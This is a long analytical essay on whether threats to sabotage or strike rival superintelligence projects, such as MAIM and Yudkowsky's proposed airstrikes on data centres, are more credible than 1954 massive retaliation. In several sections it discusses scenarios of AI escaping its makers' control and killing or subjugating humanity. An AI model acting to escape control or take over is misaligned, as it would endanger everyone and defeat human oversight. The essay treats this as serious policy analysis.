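# Whether Survival Stakes Make Threats Against AI Projects More Credible Than Massive Retaliation Was

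## What massive retaliation threatened, and what makes a threat believable

Massive retaliation was a policy of answering aggression, even limited aggression, with nuclear force at places the defender chose. The United States adopted it in 1953 and announced it in January 1954, hoping to deter the Soviet Union and China without matching the size of their armies. Many strategists doubted that a president would carry out such a threat over a minor territory once Soviet bombers could reach American cities, and in the early 1960s the Kennedy administration sought alternatives. The policy remains a useful test case for credibility, the degree to which the target of a threat believes the threatener would carry it out.

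Some writers propose that states should deter rivals from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, by threatening to sabotage or attack their projects. They argue that rivals would believe this threat because the threatening state's own survival would be at stake, which it was not on most of the frontiers that massive retaliation covered. Whether that difference makes the threat credible depends on what was wrong with the threat of 1954.

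### What Dulles announced, and why

John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, presented the policy of massive retaliation on 12 January 1954 in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He said local defence would always matter but could not by itself contain the land power of the communist world. The United States and its allies would therefore reinforce it with "the further deterrent of massive retaliatory power". Dulles objected that the older approach let the enemy choose the battle. A country that met every attack where it came had to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, in Asia, the Near East and Europe, with old weapons and new ones.

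Dulles never directly mentioned nuclear weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine has noted, but few listeners can have missed that he meant them. Ten weeks earlier, Eisenhower had approved NSC 162/2, a secret policy statement by the National Security Council (1953), the president's committee of senior officials on foreign and military affairs. In it, the council resolved that in the event of hostilities the United States would "consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions". The council also decided to keep that sentence from the public until it had considered the matter further.

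Much of the reasoning was about money. Dulles put the cost of American security at over $50 billion a year and the projected budget deficits at $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. (The council had estimated only $3.8 billion for 1954; Dulles was presumably quoting projections the administration had inherited.) The council feared that deficits this large would lead to inflation or to taxes high enough to stifle growth. An earlier council paper, the *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy*, named Soviet power and a serious weakening of the economy as the two principal threats to the survival of American values and institutions. Dulles wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost", and nuclear bombers were cheaper than army divisions.

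He explained the logic by comparing it to policing. Householders lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home; they rely on a police force that can punish burglars. In an earlier version for voters, which American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* quotes, Dulles wanted aggressors to expect that "they will lose in punishment more than they can gain by aggression". Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening harm in return. An armed guard is an example of deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Denial is usually easier to believe, since a guard who is already in the house has little choice about fighting. The police, however, must decide after the burglary whether going after the burglar is worth the trouble, and a burglar may guess that it is not.

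Most of the places Dulles proposed to protect, moreover, belonged to other countries. A threat to fight in defence of an ally rather than oneself is called extended deterrence. Such a threat also raises the doubt that Charles de Gaulle later pressed as president of France, about whether any country will risk its own destruction for another.

The policy in practice was less absolute than the slogan. NSC 162/2 called for ready ground forces as well as bombers, and officials began to soften the formula almost at once. *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a March 1954 commentary, lists the adjustments. Eisenhower denied that the doctrine was new, while Dulles still called it new, but in more modest terms. Officials assured Congress and the allies that retaliation would need their consent, conceded that conventional weapons were still necessary, and said the response would depend on the facts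 of each case. Even so, the commentary found nobody in power who questioned the doctrine itself.

### Why critics found it hard to believe

Before Dulles spoke, the council had already foreseen that the threat would lose force. In NSC 162/2 it judged that Soviet aircraft, flying one-way missions, could already do serious damage to the United States. It expected a stage of "atomic plenty" in which each side could inflict critical damage on the other and neither could prevent major retaliation. As general war grew more devastating for both sides, the council wrote, the threat of it "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression". By the end of 1954 a draft successor policy, *Basic National Security Policy*, described the Soviet challenge, including Soviet progress toward nuclear plenty, as a greater peril than any the country had ever faced.

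The most detailed public critique came from William Kaufmann, a political scientist then at Princeton, who published "The Requirements of Deterrence" in November 1954. According to Li (2018), *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, a history thesis on the Pentagon's civilian strategists, Kaufmann held that a country making a threat must convince the enemy of three things: that it can act, that it could do harm outweighing what the enemy hopes to gain, and that it really would act in the circumstances it has named. He thought massive retaliation did not meet these requirements.

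The weakness lay mainly in the last of them, and Kaufmann traced it to what the United States would lose by carrying out the threat. A threat looks real only if both sides think that carrying it out would be worth the losses to the threatener. Suppose that Soviet or Chinese forces seize some territory on the edge of Asia. If the United States answers by bombing Soviet cities, it can expect to lose cities of its own, which are worth far more than the territory. Soviet leaders can work this out before they move, and so can the president who would have to give the order. Threatening a heavier attack does not help, because carrying it out would invite heavier retaliation.

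Both sides of the argument appealed to the Korean War. Dulles credited the 1953 armistice partly to the enemy's fear that the fighting might spread beyond the limits and methods it had chosen. If he was right, Korea was an early success for the kind of threat he was announcing, but historians still dispute how much that fear counted. Kaufmann pointed out that the United States had suffered some 137,000 casualties in Korea without using a nuclear weapon, and that an enemy could judge from that record how Washington would behave in the next small war. He proposed preparing to fight such wars by conventional means, and later wrote that even a hundred Koreas would do less damage than one nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union.

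According to the American Political Science Association's obituary, *William W. Kaufmann* (2009), US Army officers passed the essay around avidly because it gave their service a reason to exist. The Army's stake in the argument is some reason to discount the essay's warm reception, but not its logic. Henry Kissinger, then a young scholar of strategy, reached a similar verdict in 1956, objecting in *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* that massive retaliation exposed the United States to risks out of proportion to its objectives.

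The Eisenhower administration's war plan shows how far out of proportion the retaliation could be to the provocation. According to the obituary, if the Soviets had invaded any part of the free world, even without using nuclear weapons, the Strategic Air Command would have launched its whole arsenal of 3,423 bombs and warheads. The plan would have killed 285 million Russians and Chinese. Kaufmann, who joined the Pentagon as an adviser in 1961, recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996) that the plan was so horrifying that a president would have found it extremely difficult to order. He had been a party to the dispute and was speaking 35 years later, but he had worked with the people who would have advised on the order.

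Two crises are often used to illustrate the problem. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Washington made no nuclear threat. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. Hungary therefore shows the limits of what Washington was prepared to threaten. Eisenhower and Dulles did signal that they might use nuclear weapons over Quemoy, a small island just off the mainland that the Chinese Nationalists held and that communist China shelled in 1954–55 and again in 1958. Only Quemoy tests whether an enemy would believe a nuclear threat over something small, and the result is unclear because China never took the island but may have had other reasons to stop.

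### Capability, willingness and belief

Arguments about massive retaliation often conflate three questions: whether the threatener can act, whether it would want to when the time came, and whether the target believes that it would. Kissinger distinguished them in the early 1960s, in a passage that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, quotes in *Credibility Matters*. He wrote that deterrence requires power, the will to use it, and the potential aggressor's assessment of both. Deterrence is the product of these factors, not their sum, so it fails if any one of them is zero.

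Capability was hardly in doubt in 1954. The United States had the bombs and the aircraft, and nobody in Moscow supposed otherwise.

Willingness is harder to make believable. If the target goes ahead despite the threat, the government can no longer prevent the act and has to ask what it would gain by carrying out the threat. It might recover part of what it had lost or protect its reputation for the next crisis, but it must weigh those gains against the enemy's reply. A leader can threaten sincerely and later find that carrying out the threat makes no sense, and Schelling observed that nations have changed their minds in this way.

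The target may believe a bluff or doubt a real threat. Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, reprints a maxim that a bluff taken seriously deters better than a real threat taken for a bluff. A threat deters because the target believes it, and the threatener's willingness to carry it out matters mainly as evidence for that belief.

Critics of massive retaliation complained that carrying out the threat would hurt the United States as badly as its enemy, but Schelling pointed out that this need not matter. Pedestrians walk out in front of trucks on busy streets and the trucks stop, although a collision would be far worse for the pedestrian. Harm to the threatener is a problem only when it gives the target a reason to think the threatener will back down, and the harm the United States would have suffered gave the Soviets a very good reason to think so.

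There are two ways to make a doubtful threat more believable. One is to remove the threatener's own chance to back down, as a general does when he burns the bridge behind his army. Schelling thought that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, had managed something like this at Quemoy by stationing a large part of his best troops there under fire, so that the United States could hardly refuse to help. By that standard Dulles's 1954 formula was badly designed, because it let the United States decide whether, when and where to act, and so made clear that it could still back down. Schelling preferred a 1957 article in which Dulles discussed stronger forces in Europe that could resist an invasion on the spot, leaving the Soviets the final choice of all-out war.

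The other way to make a threat believable is to have more at stake. Schelling observed that no one doubts that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. When Churchill promised that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up all night checking whether it was the right policy. A threat to defend the homeland is credible even if nobody states it, while a country has to work to make its threats to defend places abroad credible. Schelling called this distinction between home and abroad a very tentative approximation. A more general maxim on Arms Control Wonk is that a weaker country may deter a stronger one because it values the objective highly enough, "or can make its opponent believe this". Valuing the objective highly adds nothing to deterrence if the opponent does not recognise it.

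### What a bid for superintelligence would put at stake

A superintelligence bid is a project meant to build AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A state can make such a bid without invading anyone, because the computing hardware, electricity and researchers it needs can all be within its own borders. Those who favour threatening such projects argue that the outcome could still destroy or permanently subjugate other states, and "survival stakes" refers to this danger. Their best-known scheme is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another's bids by threatening to sabotage or attack the projects.

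An AI project could threaten survival in two ways. If it succeeds, its owner could use the AI to dominate everyone else, for instance by finding a way to disarm their nuclear forces. Or the AI could escape everyone's control, including its makers', and act against human interests.

The two dangers, domination and loss of control, give the target different incentives. Under domination, the target stands to gain what the threatener stands to lose, so it has strong reason to continue and to hide its progress. The threatener would also no longer face this danger if it won the race itself. Loss of control would ruin the target too. A government that believed in this danger would have reason to stop even without a foreign threat, so one that continues presumably either does not believe in it or thinks it can manage the risk. Such a government may doubt that the threatener's alarm is sincere, particularly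 if the threatener is running a similar project at home.

Massive retaliation would have punished a conquest after it had happened, whereas an attack on an unfinished AI project would be a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability. If it worked, the project would fail or at least fall behind. This is closer to denial than to punishment, and the chance to stop the project gives the threatener a reason to act that Eisenhower would have lacked after the loss of a small island. But a target with nuclear weapons could still respond with them, as the Soviet Union could by the mid-1950s.

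Survival was also partly at stake in the earlier case. The National Security Council argued in 1953 that the progressive loss of the major industrial states to the Soviet bloc would endanger America's capacity to win a general war. It also wanted to uphold collective security in places it admitted were not strategically vital. The same nuclear threat thus covered interests of very different importance, and critics found it least believable where the interest was smallest.

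Advocates of deterring AI projects usually cite the Cold War precedent of mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. The comparison with massive retaliation is a reconstruction, but it isolates the issue better, because critics doubted that threat mainly on the grounds that carrying it out would bring more harm than the thing it protected was worth. If a government's survival were at stake, the threat would protect something more valuable, but the enemy would be just as able to hit back. Higher stakes would therefore repair the defect only if a government that feared for its survival would prefer striking to holding back when the moment came, and the state building the AI believed this early enough to stop.

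## The case that a threat to survival would be believed

Kaufmann objected to massive retaliation because the United States stood to lose more by carrying out the threat than by letting an aggressor keep its gains. A government that expected a rival's AI to destroy or subjugate its country would face a different choice, since holding back would not keep the country safe. Several writers rest their case on this difference, although they compare AI with mutual assured destruction or nuclear non-proliferation rather than with the policy of 1954. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

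1. A successful superintelligence bid could end the threatener's independence or its existence.
2. The threatener's leaders know this.
3. A state facing that loss will accept great risks to prevent it, including a risk of nuclear war.
4. The target's leaders can see all of this.
5. The target's leaders therefore believe the threat.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and two conclusions. The core argument is that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore stop rivals by force. This covers the threatener's side but leaves out the fourth premise, on which credibility also depends.

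Critics mostly attack the first premise, arguing that nobody knows what a successful bid would lead to, but the argument does not strictly need that premise to be true. A government decides whether to strike based on what it believes about the danger, even if that belief is mistaken. The target's leaders do not have to share the belief, because they may think their project is safe and still conclude that a frightened government would attack it. The argument therefore depends on whether the threatening government's leaders are frightened and whether the target's leaders can tell.

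The third premise distinguishes this case from the 1950s. Suppose, for illustration, that a president thinks a rival's project has an even chance of destroying the country, and that bombing it has a one-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war that would do the same. Bombing is then the safer course. When China shelled Quemoy, doing nothing carried almost no risk of destroying the United States, so even a small chance of nuclear war was a strong reason for restraint.

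### Fear of a rival's victory

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to act because a rival's project endangers them whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it. A government can therefore conclude that it should stop the project without deciding which outcome is more likely.

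Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM largely as a description of the situation the leading AI powers are already in, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They deny that they are advocating attacks. If they are right, the threat resembles the defence of California in Schelling's example, which nobody needs to announce because nobody doubts it. Dulles had to announce massive retaliation because an enemy would not otherwise have assumed it.

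The possible responses form an escalation ladder that begins with spying on the rival's project and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The three authors think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

This gradation makes the threat easier to believe than the one Dulles made. A government alarmed by a rival's project can start with something limited and deniable, see what happens, and go further if it must, rather than choose at once between bombing the project and giving in. The lower steps are believable even without survival stakes, since states spy on and hack one another over much smaller matters. The claim about survival matters near the top of the ladder, where an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. That is also where the threat most resembles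 massive retaliation. If sabotage works as well as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a target may take MAIM seriously whatever it believes about the threatener's fear of destruction, but if sabotage fails, the target will believe the threat only as far as it believes in that fear.

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Much of their reply defends the first two premises. They argue that most military disadvantages are harmful but tolerable. A rival's sole possession of superintelligence would be different, because a country with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way around their nuclear arsenals. Good intentions would do little to reassure other states. In the paper's example, Russia would not relax just because Washington had promised to use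 its AI only for peaceful purposes.

Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen suddenly once AI systems do AI research without human involvement, which they call intelligence recursion. They point out that the heads of leading AI companies expect something similar. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

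Executives have commercial reasons to make these forecasts, which may be wrong. But even wrong forecasts lend some support to the fourth premise, because a government whose own companies publicly predict a decisive lead has reason to expect a foreign government to believe them.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis had questioned whether governments would see the danger early enough to consider drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts already understand it, and that Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare attacks on it, because that is their job even when little is at stake. This is a good reason to expect governments to have the means of sabotage ready, but not to think their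 leaders fear for their countries' survival. It even makes that fear harder to detect, because a target that discovers routine preparations learns very little about how frightened the other side is.

Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as people come to understand the strategic facts, much as mutual assured destruction came to seem normal although it would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and several colleagues had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. A leader who could persuade the public of this would find it easier to order an attack, and the threat would be more credible.

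Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. Critics had objected that MAIM lacks features that made mutual assured destruction work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear way to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need them. The threatener acts before the danger arrives, so it does not have to withstand an attack first, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. Acting first is an advantage only while an attack could still stop the project, so the threatener has to notice the project in time.

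A threat that everyone believes may still fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would press on no matter what. Even if one did, they argue, the threat would force it to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its defiance would reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". But deterrence would already have failed by then, and the threatener would have to decide whether to attack a determined opponent's well-defended project. Kaufmann thought massive retaliation would fail when the threatener faced that kind of decision.

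The pressure to act could be even greater for states with weak AI programmes, which could not protect themselves by winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a state, Russia for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Fear of an AI that nobody controls

A government could also fear for its country's survival without fearing anyone's ambitions. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that he expected a superhumanly intelligent AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth, because nobody knew how to make such a system care about human beings. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems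 for six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little.

He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would track every specialised AI chip sold and lower the permitted amount of computing power over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied nuclear powers would run some risk of one to enforce the ban.

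Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days after publication, Yudkowsky added a note saying that he meant conventional strikes, that he supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons, and that the risk he meant was nuclear retaliation by the country whose data centre had been hit.

In the same note, Yudkowsky considered the hardest case for such a threat. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs might annihilate humanity, that Russia starts building a huge data centre, and that Russia is certain to answer any attack on the data centre with nuclear weapons. He argued that the three countries would still not think it in their interest to let Russia finish. He thought the greatest danger would be a misunderstanding, in which Russia expected its nuclear threat to make them back down while they felt they had no choice but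 to strike. They should therefore state their belief, and what they would do about it, as clearly and as early as possible. He added that doing so would be just as important if the belief were false.

This is the five-step argument without its first premise, and it shows where the argument is most likely to fail. The three powers in Yudkowsky's example are entirely willing to act, and Russia still might not believe them. His remedy is to state the threat plainly. That would help if an opponent had failed to notice the threat, but it would help less if the opponent suspected a bluff, because a bluffing government would use the same words.

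Yudkowsky developed the proposal with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, they would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war, because data centres could kill more people than nuclear weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's companion website, imagines the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believing, and saying, that their own lives depend on nobody building superintelligence. It suggests that even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test that coalition.

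If the AI would escape its makers' control, the danger is the same whether those makers are enemies, allies or a company at home. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), his latest restatement of the argument, Yudkowsky writes that superintelligence could come from data centres in Iceland if Iceland were the only place that allowed them. He compares enforcement to law, which penalises acts rather than particular people. Everyone can learn the rule in advance and avoid the penalty by keeping it.

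The absence of an enemy affects the credibility of a threat in several ways, mostly in the threatener's favour. One is that the threatener may fear extinction rather than domination. A government might prefer domination to nuclear war, since people can survive under foreign rule and may hope to regain their freedom. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940 rather than fight a hopeless war. A government that expected extinction would have no such hope, so it would have less reason to back down. The third premise is therefore more secure when the fear is loss of control than when it is domination.

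A state that makes threats because it fears losing control of AI can also prove its sincerity by giving up its own AI projects. A government that only wanted to hold back a competitor would have little reason to sacrifice its most valuable projects. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if the ban started with the United States, China would need to see that Washington was not seeking an advantage. MAIM's supporters have no equally convincing signal, because a state that wants to win the race and a state that fears losing it behave much alike.

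The target's incentives are different too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website that a government which understood the danger would not want to go ahead. North Korea defied international law by building nuclear weapons, but it has not used them, because it does not want to be destroyed. They think that people who expect some country to defy a ban are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some governments might accept those odds. Some might also believe that those are the odds. The threat matters only for such governments. To believe it, they would have to recognise that others felt a terror they did not feel themselves, and they could easily mistake that terror for a pretext.

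Yudkowsky also uses North Korea as his example in the 2026 essay. If it secretly built a large data centre, he would have the United States and China tell it that they were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut the site down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it. The critics' argument about massive retaliation applies here to the country being threatened. North Korea would be threatening nuclear war over the loss of a data centre, just as Dulles seemed to threaten it over small territories, and would have the same difficulty being believed. The parallel fails if the target's leaders think the strike is the start of an attempt to overthrow them, or if they are convinced their survival depends on finishing the AI first.

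MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares Yudkowsky's proposal with MAIM and notes that his depends on governments being able to monitor AI progress and interrupt it before systems smarter than humans appear. MAIM depends on much the same thing. Yudkowsky wants the warning to be as explicit as possible, and cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took soft British diplomatic language as a sign of weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that some ambiguity can be useful, and that an early act of sabotage can convey the warning if words do not.

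Yudkowsky's case is that if the leaders of several great powers came to fear superintelligence as he does, they would be willing to act, and others would have good reason to believe them. He does not claim that governments already share this fear, and he wrote in 2023 that he did not expect anyone to adopt his policy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, MIRI researchers ask how governments should respond even to a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

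### Whether leaders judge threats by what is at stake

The fourth premise is about how leaders judge one another, and historians and political scientists have evidence on that. Governments often assume that credibility depends on reputation, so that if a state fails to carry out one threat, nobody will believe its next. If they are right, a threat against an AI project would start out less credible, because no state has a record of going to war over such a project.

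Daryl Press, in *What causes credibility?*, his 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, tested this assumption against a simpler one, that leaders judge a threat by whether the threatener has the power to carry it out and enough at stake in the current crisis to want to. He chose three crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, which make a good test because the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down. Khrushchev, for example, set deadlines for the West to leave Berlin and let them pass. If leaders judged by past behaviour, Western officials should have taken each new Soviet threat less seriously than the last.

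Press went through American and British archives to see how officials reasoned at the time. He found instead that Soviet credibility grew over the period, as he would expect if officials were looking at power and interests. They worried constantly about their own countries' reputations but did not use the Soviet record to predict what Moscow would do. Press concluded that countries should not fight merely to build a reputation for resolve.

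Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found a similar pattern in Nazi Germany. During the crises of the 1930s, German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. They did not judge Britain and France by whether they had kept earlier commitments. Press's 2005 book, *Calculating Credibility*, combines the two sets of cases, draws on declassified documents, and reaches the same conclusion about high-stakes crises.

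These findings considerably strengthen the argument. They explain why massive retaliation was hard to believe even though American power was beyond doubt. The United States had too little at stake in much of the territory the threat covered. The findings also suggest that a government threatening an AI project would not need a history of carrying out such threats, as long as the target could see how much the government had at stake.

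The German case, however, suggests that high stakes alone do not make a threat credible. If anything, Britain and France had more at stake as Germany rearmed, because a stronger Germany was more dangerous to them. Yet German leaders took their threats less seriously because the two countries had less power to carry them out. The same might happen with an AI project belonging to a well-armed nuclear state, if the threatener has every reason to act but the target doubts that it can succeed. Press's account also casts doubt on the claim that clearer language would have stopped Hitler. If German leaders judged threats by counting divisions and aircraft, a blunter British warning would probably have made little difference.

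Press's evidence shows that leaders give weight to an adversary's interests when they can recognise them. Everyone involved in the Berlin crises knew roughly what losing the city would mean. But the stakes in a superintelligence bid depend on a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist, and Press's cases do not show how leaders judge interests of that sort.

Other scholars think that Press dismissed reputation too quickly. In a 2015 article, "Revisiting Reputation", Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that studies of crises miss an important effect, because a state with a reputation for firmness may face fewer challenges in the first place. In a statistical analysis of many disputes, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. The two findings are partly compatible, since a country's record may influence whether anyone dares to provoke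 it, while power and interests dominate once a serious confrontation is under way.

A superintelligence bid could fall under either description. The target has to decide whether to begin or continue a project long before anyone issues an ultimatum, and at that stage the threatener's record may matter a good deal. If so, a government that had complained for years about foreign AI projects and done nothing would find it harder to deter the next one. Press's findings suggest that once a confrontation had begun, this earlier passivity might not count against the government. They also suggest a limit to what it could gain from small acts of sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja recommend partly to show that the threatener is willing to go further. Leaders who pay little attention to an adversary's past conduct would not infer from a cyberattack that an airstrike was coming, unless they also learned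 something new from it about how much the adversary had to lose.

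## The case that the stakes are too uncertain to carry the threat

Objectors to threats against AI projects point out that a government facing a superintelligence bid cannot see what it stands to lose, whereas officials in the Berlin crises could. When North Korean troops crossed into South Korea in June 1950, President Truman had to decide whether to fight, but nobody had to convince him that an attack was under way. The loss from a superintelligence bid is only a forecast, so advisers would have to persuade a president or a Politburo that some buildings full of computers will, within months or years, let their owner subdue every other country or produce an AI that nobody can control.

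The danger of acting is much easier to picture. If a government bombs those buildings and their owner has nuclear weapons, a war could begin the same day. The objectors think the government would probably wait, and that the target would expect it to. The comparison with 1954 is a reconstruction, but their argument implies that the new threat is in one respect harder to believe than the old one. Soviet leaders might have doubted that Washington cared enough about a small territory, but they had no reason to doubt that it would recognise an invasion.

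### How much a government would have to believe

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, set two conditions for a strike. A government must know that a rival is about to dominate it, and it must prefer a risk of war to being dominated. They think the first condition is demanding, because leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence would be decisive, not just possible in theory, before anyone had seen it used.

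The forecast could be wrong in several ways. AI might keep improving at a pace that rivals can match, as it did between 2022 and 2025, or the trailing country might steal the leader's models. A defender of MAIM, commenting beneath the essay, counted such a theft as a mild form of MAIM, since it narrows the gap. That is a fair point about MAIM, but it does not help the case for survival stakes, because a government that can protect itself by stealing a model has less need to risk a war.

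*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that its owner could get its way in every field indefinitely. It points out that America's adversaries might be unsure whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten their survival. These doubts compound. If Chinese leaders thought the first condition had an even chance of being true, and each later one had an even chance if those before it were true, they would see one chance in eight of the outcome they feared. They might also expect the advantage to be temporary.

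Patell and Guest conclude that Washington would only have to reassure its adversaries enough to keep them from starting a preventive war, not convince them that they were perfectly safe. The target of a threat can therefore try to make the threatener less afraid, instead of stopping its project or ignoring the warning.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than a single leap to dominance, and to arrive in some fields well before others. Even a brilliant scientific idea has to go through testing and manufacture before it gives anyone an advantage. If he is right, no country will face a single moment at which it must act or be subjugated. But Mazarr also says that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden leap might be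 tempted to attack. His forecast therefore weakens the threat only if governments come to share it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think this could change, and that war would become much more likely if it were evident that the rival's best systems were rapidly improving themselves.

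### Whether the target could deter the strike

A government convinced of the danger would still need a strike worth ordering. Mazarr, restating a critique he published with Rehman and Karl Mueller in 2025, says the basic threat "just isn't credible". He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, a difficulty that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises too. And the threat gives a state a reason to hurry, because if it finished its AI project before anyone attacked, it could use its new superiority to prevent the attack.

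The first of these points assumes that the attacker must destroy most of the rival's AI industry. Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind the narrower aim of disrupting a particular project that needs a great deal of computing power in one place. A few very large sites would be easier to hit than hundreds of scattered ones. But the attacker would need to know which sites mattered, and a rival that expected an attack could spread its work around.

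Wildeford and Delaney's main objection is that the target could deter the strike. They cite the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore have to weigh the risk of nuclear war even before sabotaging an American project, and more so before firing missiles at one. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The attack might also fail, since the United States could rebuild a ruined data centre or move the training elsewhere.

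Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American warning for a different purpose, to show that a threat can work without a precise red line. They point out that nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although American generals have never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. But if that vague warning has protected the grid, a similar one might protect data centres, so the example also supports Wildeford and Delaney. It is weak evidence for both sides, because rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons.

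Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could go further and commit in advance to "massive retaliation" against anyone who attacked its AI projects, though they describe this as risky. It would also revive the problem of 1954, because a president who had lost some data centres would have to decide whether retaliating was worth losing American cities. China might reasonably doubt that the president would retaliate. Each side would then be making a threat that the other found hard to believe, and it is not obvious which would back down. The side that could stop after a small act of sabotage would have an advantage, because its opponent would have to decide whether to turn a limited attack into a general war.

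That advantage depends on small acts of sabotage doing enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that well-funded projects may become very hard to sabotage, partly because they could use many AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Deterrence would then rest on threats of missile attack, which they call dangerously unstable. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure, along with promises by both countries not to attack each other's projects. If the infrastructure became secure but the promises failed, a frightened government would lose its milder options and have to rely on the most dangerous one.

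*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), tries to estimate how likely such a war is over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. According to Import AI, a newsletter that quotes the study, it considers four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first country to get there will keep its lead.

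Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one first. The abstract of a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports both findings.

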